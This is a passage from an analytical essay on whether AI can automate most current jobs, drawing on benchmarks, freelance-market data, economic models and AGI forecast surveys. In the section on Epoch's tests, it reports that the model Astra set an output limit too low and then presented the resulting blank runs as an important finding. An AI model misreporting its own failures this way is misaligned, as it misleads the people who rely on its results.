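Gemini 4 Carbon's scores on Agents' Last Exam show a similar effect in real data. On the same tasks, the model scores 77.4 percent when partial success counts and 45.9 percent when it doesn't.

However, this can't be the whole explanation. Longer projects usually have more parts, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long the professional had taken, success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models of July couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a trained person, but they could finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours.

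Failures seem to depend more on which skills a project needs than on how many steps it has. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks may be excellent at writing and research but very poor at 3D modeling. That weakness would make it fail only a few tasks in a collection of office work, but it would ruin almost every architecture project, however good the written proposal is.

Welingelichte Kringen reports that AI does best on sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports, and finding and organizing data. It has the most trouble when many files must be consistent, as in a building plan or a model of a house that has to look right from every side. Programming projects also often go wrong, which is surprising because these models do so well on programming tests.

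### One organization's own work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models had to use tools and gather context as an employee would, whereas a freelance brief has to make sense to an outsider.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the two leading systems, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the items on the rubric, the list of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the system.

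Meeting two-thirds of the rubric doesn't mean completing two-thirds of the job, partly because the items aren't equally difficult. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Someone also has to find the third that is wrong. Suppose a report takes an employee six hours to write. If checking the AI's version takes two hours, and repairing that third takes three because it is the hardest part, the AI saves one hour. If checking took an hour longer, the AI would save no time.

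Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment testing other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from, but its chart was cluttered with information, while an Epoch designer made a simple, clear one.

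The 65 percent also excludes making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the average score may stay low while AI automates more of the work.

Epoch soon repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2, which had more than doubled its predecessor's rate on freelance projects. Fable 5.2 may have improved considerably on Epoch's rubric without reaching the standard, but its freelance gains did not make it ready to do an Epoch researcher's work.

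### What the tests leave out

| Test | Work the model gets | Who judges it | Best result | What a real job would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One task, already described | Experts in the profession | Near parity with professionals by 2025 | Deciding which task needs doing |
| Agents' Last Exam | A longer workflow with a checkable answer | A program | 45.9% completed | Work with no single right answer |
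| Remote Labor Index | A whole project with a full brief | Trained evaluators and experts | 41.3% completed | A client who is vague or changes the request |
| Epoch's Automation Reports | A regular duty in one organization | The organization's own standards | 65% of requirements met | Colleagues, and responsibility over months |

None of the four tests continues into a second month of work. An accountant who books an invoice wrongly in March has to explain it in June, and by then should have stopped making that mistake. Each test starts afresh, so a model's score doesn't depend on whether it learns from its mistakes or remembers its client. We therefore can't use these tests to judge whether Patel is right that AI can't hold a job because it lacks continual learning.

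Tests of complete automation also have the AI work without help. A firm could let a person handle the client and the awkward files and leave the rest to software. The tests would miss most of the effect of splitting work this way, so it makes sense to look at what people are paying for.

### What freelance clients stopped buying

Freelance markets should react early to automation, because clients who no longer need a freelancer can simply stop posting jobs. Siddiq (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarizes the results. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the types of work most exposed to language models. In those types, a freelancer's education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful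 for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

AI can lower the value of a skill without completing a whole project. For example, a client who can fix a mediocre translation with a chatbot has less reason to pay extra for an excellent translator.

More recent counts show larger falls. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites an analysis by Vollna, a data company, of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with writing down 32 percent and translation down 20 percent. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent and the whole market by 19.1 percent. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was clearly hurting contracts of $500 or less.

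AI probably didn't cause all of this. When a whole marketplace shrinks by a fifth, clients may also be short of money or buying elsewhere. But an automation rate is a poor guide to demand, since writing jobs disappeared in 2025, when the best agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The index contains relatively little writing and counts only work that AI does alone. It therefore excludes cases such as a shop owner who replaces a freelancer by asking a chatbot for product descriptions and correcting them herself.

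Demand for some work grew. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13 percent, so clients spent about 65 percent more (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). In professional services where a specialist uses AI, the number of contracts rose by 72 percent and earnings by 22 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

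Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work for those who use it. The finding about budgets could also be explained by clients doing the small jobs themselves and posting only the large ones, which would make the average project grow even if nobody's workload did. Still, the companies' figures fit Siddiq's results and the fall in small contracts reasonably well. AI is taking over cheap, self-contained pieces of work, and clients are still paying people to combine them.

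### What employers have done

Most jobs aren't freelance contracts, but evidence from ordinary employers is weaker. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) compared 34.8 million job postings by American public companies with data on weekly AI agent use. He considered a firm more exposed if its share price tended to move with that use. Firms one standard deviation more exposed than average, roughly the 84th percentile, had 2.1 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower growth over nine.

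After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents much more capable, the six-month difference was 4.7 percent, mostly in jobs below senior level. Once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents, exposure to AI use in general made no clear difference. This fits the idea that AI's ability to finish work matters more than its ability to answer questions. But share prices reflect investors' guesses about firms, and firms whose shares follow AI use may be cutting back for other reasons.

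IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a study of French job vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and a research group that monitors threatened jobs. The study compares occupations within the same sector by the share of their work that AI could affect. For every 10 percentage points added to that share, vacancies had grown 12.4 percent less since the launch of ChatGPT. The figure was 10.8 percent for Germany and 10.2 percent for Sweden. In several groups of occupations, including accounting, vacancies were 20 to 35 percent below the level expected from trends in their sectors.

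The French data show no clear difference between junior and experienced workers, whereas Tsyvinski finds an effect only below senior level. The studies aren't directly comparable, because one ranks firms and the other occupations, and someone with four years' experience may not be senior. A fall mainly in junior vacancies would suggest that AI can do the simple parts of a profession. If vacancies are falling equally for experienced people, either AI can do more than the tests suggest or something else is reducing vacancies in those occupations. The French study does not claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

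Executives report much smaller effects. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes an international survey in which 78 percent of firms used AI but reported almost no net change in employment from it over three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The employment result is compatible with the vacancy studies, which compare exposed jobs with other jobs rather than measuring total employment. A firm that doesn't replace a departing bookkeeper but hires another electrician would report no net change.

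None of these studies shows software doing most of the jobs in any occupation. Slow adoption could explain that, but present systems also fall well short of functional AGI on the tests, which don't depend on adoption.

### Missing skills or missing generality

The Remote Labor Index mostly supports the view that AI lacks particular skills rather than a general ability. Failures depend on the kind of project, not its length. Many of them, like the AI judge's errors, happen because models are bad at using professional software, a skill developers can train. Better training in such skills also explains the jump from 17.9 to 41.3 percent between two versions of one model more easily than a new general ability does. Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 on similar projects. That would be a flaw in a test of generality, but the narrow route to automation relies on training models for particular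 kinds of work.

The models at Epoch could write the code and draw the charts, so a lack of software skill doesn't explain their failures. They didn't notice that an experiment had gone wrong, or see what to leave out of a graphic. Models also score poorly on spreadsheet work, even though spreadsheets are far simpler to operate than 3D programs and leave plenty of records to train on. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets, the best result Snorkel AI lists is 15.8 percent, from Astra.

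These failures look more like the missing judgment that Patel describes, but fixing them may not require general intelligence. AI once couldn't make the basic chart either, and Epoch now leaves much of that work to Fable 5.1. With enough examples, developers may likewise be able to teach AI to notice that an experiment is broken. That would support the narrow route only if the skill carried over to other employers' experiments without someone preparing new examples for each one.

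Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by having a skilled person operate the software for the model, following its instructions without correcting them. If GPT-5.5's bathroom then came out right, the model had lacked only the ability to use the program. Astra's pilot experiment would still have gone wrong, because Astra chose the wrong limit and drew the wrong conclusion from the blank answers.

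## What would count as automating most current jobs

To count as functional AGI, AI must be able to do most current jobs as well and as cheaply as people. But "current", "most" and "automating" can each have several meanings, some of which require far more intelligence than others.

### Current jobs

Two hundred years ago, most people in most countries worked on farms. Machines that nobody considers intelligent now do most of the ploughing, threshing and milking those people did. If someone in 1826 had defined AGI as machinery able to do most current jobs, twentieth-century farm machines would have nearly met the definition.

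In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024) thinks this kind of history counts against definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter. He argues that once a technology outperforms people at some work, that work becomes less valuable and people find something else to do. Nobody a thousand years ago could have predicted that there would be financial controllers or rheumatologists. He finds it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would outperform people at work they invent in response to it.

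Whether Togelius's objection succeeds depends on whether the list of jobs is fixed or renewing. A fixed list contains the jobs of a particular date, as in Miessler's "knowledge worker from 2022", and a job stays on it even after the last person stops doing it. A renewing list contains whatever people do for a living at the time of the test. The objection has no force against a fixed list, but it is strong against a renewing one, because people leave the work that machines do well and the list fills up with work that machines do badly.

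Developers can work through a fixed list of occupations one at a time, but they can never finish a list that keeps gaining new ones. Suppose new kinds of work replace a share *d* of all jobs each year. Software that can do every job today but never learns a new one can still do a share (1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup> of jobs after *t* years.

| Jobs that new kinds of work replace each year | Share of jobs the software can do after 10 years | Years until it can do only half |
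|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 69 |
| 2% | 82% | 34 |
| 5% | 60% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 7 |

These rates are invented. At the slower ones, engineers who retrained the software every year could easily keep up, so the software would need no general ability to learn. At 10 percent they would have more trouble, because new jobs would have few records to train on. Software that starts out able to do only 60 percent of jobs would also fall below half sooner, after about nine years at 2 percent a year.

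Togelius goes too far in calling the claim preposterous. None of the machines in his history could learn new work, so the new jobs went to people. A machine that could learn would be able to start a new kind of work as soon as people could, which is what Byrnes expects of AGI.

If the list of jobs keeps renewing, a machine could also fall short for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas predicts that the "relational sector", goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved, will remain scarce. A ballet company may sell tickets because its dancers are human. Chess tournaments still sell tickets for this reason, although computers are better players. If most people eventually earned their living this way, a machine with every human ability would still be unable to do most jobs.

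Togelius also imagines taking a language model, a computer and a big battery back to the distant past. The model couldn't milk the cows or bring in the wheat, and the economy could support only a few wise advisers. The same software could therefore meet an economic definition of AGI in one century and fail it in another. Togelius concludes that AGI is a useless concept. A milder conclusion is that an economic definition should specify a date, a place and the duties of each job, since an accountant in 2036 may have the same title as one in 2026 but do different work.

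### How many jobs make "most"

A few occupations make up a large share of the workforce. The table lists the six largest in the United States, with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*. The last column is a rough judgment about the usual duties, not an official classification.

| Occupation | Workers (millions) | Does the work need a body? |
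|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 | Yes |
| Retail salespersons | 3.9 | Partly |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.9 | Yes |
| General and operations managers | 3.5 | Mostly not |
| Registered nurses | 3.4 | Yes |
| Cashiers | 3.1 | Partly |

These six occupations together employ 22.1 million people, or about one worker in seven. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 6.4 million construction and extraction workers, or 4.1 percent of national employment, which implies a total of about 156 million workers.

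Half the workforce is about 78 million people. No other occupation is larger than cashiers, so reaching half takes at least 24 occupations. If the rest averaged 1.1 million workers each, as many as there are construction laborers, it would take about 57. So a few dozen of the several hundred occupations the bureau counts probably employ half of all American workers.

Automating most jobs with narrow systems would be easier if "most" refers to workers rather than occupations. Developers would then need systems for a few dozen occupations, each with millions of people whose work they could record. To cover most occupations, they would need systems for hundreds, including small ones like ship chartering that leave few records and offer little profit. A general ability to learn would save far more effort in that case.

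A third option is to weight jobs by money. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes for a particular job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of "money-weighted" jobs. Weighting by money makes well-paid jobs count for more. Care aides are about 2.8 percent of American workers, but if they earned half the average wage, they would count for only 1.4 percent of the total.

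### Work that needs a body

Three of the six largest occupations involve handling patients or food, and they account for 11.6 million of the 22.1 million workers. Salespeople and cashiers handle goods too, but shops can remove much of that work without robots by selling online or having customers scan their own shopping. Only the managers could do most of their work on a computer, though they may also have to walk around a warehouse.

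The largest occupations probably make the economy look more physical than it is, because office work tends to be divided into many smaller professions. Still, physical jobs make it much harder for software alone to automate half of all jobs. If 40 percent of jobs need a body, software has to be able to do five-sixths of the rest to reach half. If 50 percent do, it has to be able to do all the rest. A larger share of physical jobs therefore means software has to do more of the work that Patel and Byrnes think takes general intelligence.

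Weighting jobs by wages lowers the bar somewhat if physical jobs pay less. If the physical jobs in the 40 percent case paid two-thirds as much as the others, software would need to do jobs that account for about 72 percent of non-physical wages, down from 83 percent. But physical work isn't always badly paid. Construction and extraction workers earned an average of $65,360 in May 2025, compared with $69,770 for all workers.

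Robots are already used commercially where the work is repetitive or the surroundings change little, such as in welding car bodies or moving goods around warehouses. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities and handle more variety, but their operators choose where they drive. A care aide can't limit the variety in the same way, because each client has a different bathroom and one of them may refuse to get out of bed. If automating most jobs includes physical work, machines will therefore need to be more adaptable as well as able to do manual tasks.

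Developers may get around this by recording people's movements. *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (2026), a report by the Italian broadcaster Radio Radio, quotes a commentator who says that circulating images appear to show textile workers in Bangladesh wearing webcams on their heads so that humanoid robots can learn from their gestures. The report doesn't confirm the images. If they are genuine, they show the collection of training data, which is a much earlier step than having a robot that can do the job.

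### Jobs that AI could do but doesn't

Employers may keep giving people jobs that an AI system could do. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic on economics, models which jobs these would be. He starts by assuming that AGI exists, meaning that people know how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. This includes assuming that computers can control suitable machines for physical work, and that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch in therapy and nursing.

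For any one kind of work, the amount that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*

where *L* is human labor, *Q* is the computing power that goes into the work, and *α* is how much computing it takes to replace one unit of labor. If *α* is 50, then 50 units of computing do as much as one worker. Before AGI, *α* is infinite for some work, because no amount of computing would do it. With AGI, it is finite for everything.

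The equation is the same whether one system does all the work or a separate program does each kind, and whether or not any of them can learn. Restrepo's definition of AGI therefore depends only on what work AI can do. A collection of narrow programs and robots would meet it if together they could do all work, which is a stricter requirement than being able to do most jobs.

He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include energy, food, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming enormously expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

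Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit while the number of people doesn't. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, the rest of the economy would outgrow it, and the price of that work would rise until it was worth using computers for it. So in the long run computers do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some too. The price of supplementary work doesn't have to rise in this way, so some of it may stay entirely human.

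Wages then depend on the price of computing. Suppose replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of output. An accountant who works that hour frees the computing power for other uses, so competition sets the wage at $30, however rich everyone else becomes. Now suppose a potter earns $25 an hour, and replacing that hour would take $40 of computing. Firms will automate the potter's work only if the pay rises above $40, because until then the computing is worth more elsewhere.

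Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn no less than before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce as much as they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much outside it. The proof assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources. It could fail if farmers in the zone had to bid against data centers for land or electricity. The result also applies only to total wages, so an individual accountant could still lose a great deal.

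*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents Restrepo's model as a forecast, but Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. He doesn't estimate how much of today's work is supplementary. Bottleneck and supplementary work are hard to separate even in the largest occupations. A fast-food worker feeds people, which Restrepo counts as a bottleneck, but also provides hospitality, which he counts as supplementary.

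The model also shows that "as cheaply as people do" is a problematic test, because AI can lower the wages it is compared with. If software can do an accountant's work for $30 an hour and the accountant used to earn $50, the software is cheaper. Once the accountant's wage has fallen to $30, the software is no longer cheaper, and a potter earning $25 was always cheaper than the machine. The definition therefore has to compare AI's cost with wages from before AI entered the market. Otherwise, AI could stop meeting the definition because it had succeeded.

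In Restrepo's model, how long a job goes unautomated after automation becomes feasible depends on what is scarce. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is finding good methods, firms automate a task as soon as somebody finds out how, and pay can fall suddenly when a worker's last remaining task is automated. If computing power is scarce, a task may be feasible to automate for years before anyone uses computing power for it, and wages change gradually.

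Restrepo puts the economy's peak computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, all of today's computers together could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Software for tax returns surely needs much less. But if automating most jobs took as much computing as a brain does, computing would be so scarce that almost everyone would still have work even if AGI existed in Restrepo's sense.

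The model leaves out other causes of delay. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that firms need years to build products and reorganize. Catalini and colleagues stress the cost of checking the machines' work.

### When teams compete with AI

In Restrepo's model, workers compete with computing separately for each kind of work. In the essay *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, October 2026) and the paper behind it, *Organizing Intelligence*, people and AI systems form firms that compete with each other. A firm's output depends on its members' competence, which is how good they are at the work itself, and their coordination, which is how well they work together as the firm grows.

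The paper's example has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are very good at helping others work together. A product needs both code and text, so a team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills:

competence = 2 / (1/*coding* + 1/*writing*)

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8, because their weaker skill limits it. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", since nobody in the team has that competence alone.

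One definition of minimal AGI is AI that at least equals the average person's competence and coordination when each person works alone. In one example, that means a competence of about 1.69, which any mixed team easily beats. Firms can run as many copies of the AI as they like at a fixed cost per copy. The extra output lowers prices, and wages fall with them.

| | Specialists' wage | Coordinators' wage |
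|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

All 14 people still have jobs with minimal AGI, so AI can match the average person and still be far from functional AGI. In the last row, coordinators earn more than specialists because they can make many capable copies of the AI more productive, even though coordinators would score lowest on a test of individual skills.

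Coordination also determines how large a firm should be. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *k*) − 1

where *k* is the average coordination score.

| Coordination score | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

As a firm grows, each person in it produces less, because people's attention is limited, much of what they know is hard to pass on, and they have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI model could share everything they know and pursue the same goal. If each copy produced more as the firm grew, one giant AI firm could undercut all the others in a large enough market, even if the copies were only modestly skilled at the tasks.

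Current systems don't seem close. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, partly because agents misunderstood each other or lost information when passing work on. In another study, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to cooperation between agents.

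These results matter for the plan to replace workers with many narrow systems, because a firm run by a thousand excellent programs would still perform badly if they didn't keep track of each other's work. We can't tell from the model whether good coordination requires general intelligence, because the model includes coordination only as a score, with no account of what produces it.

### Whether wages fall first

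In a note published on November 5, Imas concluded from the model that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before employment or market structure. Stable employment would then be weak evidence that AI is having no effect, according to Radio Radio's account of the essay. Upwork's figures fit this pattern in one part of the market, generative AI work, where the number of contracts multiplied while earnings per contract fell.

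However, the order depends on how far wages can fall before people leave. In the main example, a person who doesn't work for a firm gets the equivalent of a wage of 0.25, so almost any job is worth keeping. The same paper includes a case where that figure is 1. As the AI's skills improve from 3 to about 3.3, the specialists' employment in one type of firm falls from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker), while wages don't change because they are already at the minimum anyone will accept. In another case, employment drops suddenly from twelve specialists to none, and their extra pay disappears at the same moment.

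A legal minimum wage would presumably work in a similar way. Where pay can't fall, firms would cut jobs instead, so employment would be the better sign of what AI can do. Imas and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, which is appropriate because they chose the model's numbers to make the mechanisms clear.

The two models make very different assumptions about AGI, which explains much of the difference in their conclusions.

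| | Restrepo | Imas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI can do | Every kind of work, given enough computing | At least as much as the average person working alone |
| What holds it back | The supply of computing | Weak coordination, and the cost of each copy |
| Why people may keep jobs | Their work saves computing, or isn't worth automating | Their skills complement each other |

Functional AGI lies between the two, since it requires more than matching the average person and less than doing all work. Neither model includes learning on the job. Restrepo starts with a list of all valuable work, and Imas and colleagues give each AI system fixed scores at each stage. Their results therefore can't settle Patel's claim that a system must learn continually to do a job at all.

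### Who decides

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a shared definition of AGI because, under their agreement, Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe leaked documents that required OpenAI's technology to generate $100 billion in profits before the company could declare AGI. They point out that the documents leave it unclear what it means for AI to "generate" a profit. If ordinary sales count, any successful product will eventually reach that threshold. They guess from the revenue of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that this might take ten years.

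In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This is better than a profit test because experts can examine what a system does. But before it could look at any evidence, a panel applying the charter's wording would have to choose a date for the list of jobs, a rule for counting them, a way to treat physical work, and a set of wages to compare with the cost of the software.

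OpenAI would also benefit from a definition that its systems already met, and Microsoft from one that those systems wouldn't meet for years. Fletcher and Vu Khan expect such a threshold to reward delay and vagueness about what systems can do. The same problem arises in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, where he claims that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. Yet more than a year after those models came out, the best agents still failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index.

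## How the choice of definition moves forecast dates

Changing the wording of a definition can move forecast dates by decades. In October 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though one would expect them to be close because an occupation is a set of tasks.

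### Every task and every occupation

Both dates come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 edition, which 2,778 researchers answered. The date for tasks is the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The date for occupations is the forecast for "full automation of labor", which requires only that someone could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

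Both questions include instructions to consider "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes just from being human, as in jury service. Both definitions are functional but stricter than functional AGI, which requires only that AI be able to do most jobs.

| When asked | Even odds for every task (HLMI) | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
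| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The results in the last row were published in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers had answered 21 months earlier. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for researchers to invite.

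If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. Yet in all four editions of the survey, respondents' forecasts have put full automation later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and don't know the cause, and according to Portfolio, the 2024 edition doesn't explain it either.

Respondents may think, as Patel does, that a job is more than its tasks. They could then expect machines to do each of an accountant's tasks decades before a machine could hold the job. But "every task" should include noticing that a client is in trouble and learning from last month's mistake, and the survey had no question about what respondents counted as a task.

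Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Before the question on full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and date that too. Anyone who has just thought about the job that is hardest to automate will probably choose a late date for all jobs. The HLMI question didn't follow any such questions, and only it included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

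A forecast date for automating "all" occupations depends on when the last one becomes automatable. Suppose each of 500 occupations independently has a 99 percent chance of being automatable by 2050. The probability that all 500 are automatable by then is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 percent, even though nearly all of them will be. The same reasoning should make the date for "every task" later still, since there are more tasks than occupations. Perhaps people who read "every task" imagine one very capable machine, while people who have just gone through a list of occupations imagine machines taking over those occupations one at a time.

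### What the averages hide

Grace and colleagues get a single date by fitting a curve to each person's answers, averaging the probabilities for each year, and finding the year when the average reaches 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual answers from 2023 and found that, for full automation by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100 percent. The average then passes 50 percent at a date that few people in either group would have chosen. By the same method, the average probability of full automation doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

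The averaging explains only part of the gap. Among respondents who gave a number of years, the median answers for a 50% chance were still 50 years apart, at 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. Those who named a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named a probability put it 34 years away.

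Adamczewski combines the task and occupation answers into one forecast, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He does this partly because news reports mostly quote the earlier HLMI date and leave out the later one. This is a fairer summary of what the researchers said, but the two answers are inconsistent, and combining them doesn't show how the researchers would answer if someone pointed that out.

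His figures also suggest that respondents would give a much earlier date than 2116 if asked about most jobs. For retail salespeople, one of the largest occupations in the United States, respondents who named a probability gave even odds of automation by 2043, and most of those who named a year chose one before 2043.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the late date differently in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND. They write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. The wording of the question excludes deployment, though some respondents may also have mistakenly included it.

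### Tests, panels and single occupations

Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines general AI by performance on specific tests, without reference to jobs. Its question on "weakly general AI" is about when a single system will pass a limited Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. For its question on the "first general AI system," the system must pass a harder Turing test with images and sound, score highly on an exam covering dozens of subjects, give good answers to programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

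These criteria are cognitive, except for the model car, which also requires manual skill. A system could meet all of them and still be unable to keep a client's books for a month. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the other version. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters once expected such thresholds to be met in about 50 years, but by 2025 expected about five, even where the criteria include robotics.

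An October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers also defined AGI cognitively, as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it in three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031. The sample is small, but it shows how much of the disagreement about dates comes from people who think AGI already exists.

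Shane Legg gives even odds that "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, will exist by 2028. That is far less than the best people can do. This definition is compatible with his view that it is premature to declare AGI now.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, sets a much higher standard. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050.

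These two numbers are easy to misread. If an expert gives AGI an 80 percent chance of coming before 2100, and a 50 percent chance of coming by 2050 if it comes before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), so the expert's date for even odds is later than 2050. The 80 percent is also a forecast of what panelists will agree on, and people may disagree for years about a system that already exists. The institute had to correct an earlier report for similar wording. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the report had presented a forecast of how many panelists would choose a description of AI progress as if it were the probability of that progress.

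Some of the most alarming dates are for a single occupation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only even odds of happening before 2029.

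They changed their minds because METR had concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly due to AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there before reaching this estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

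### Why the dates don't give an order

| What the forecast is about | Kind of definition | When asked | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Functional, one occupation | November 2026 | 2027 |
| "Minimal AGI" (Legg) | Cognitive | 2025 | 2028 |
| "Weakly general AI" (Metaculus) | Cognitive | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| AGI (Cybernews survey) | Cognitive | October 2026 | 2029 to 2031, for the median respondent |
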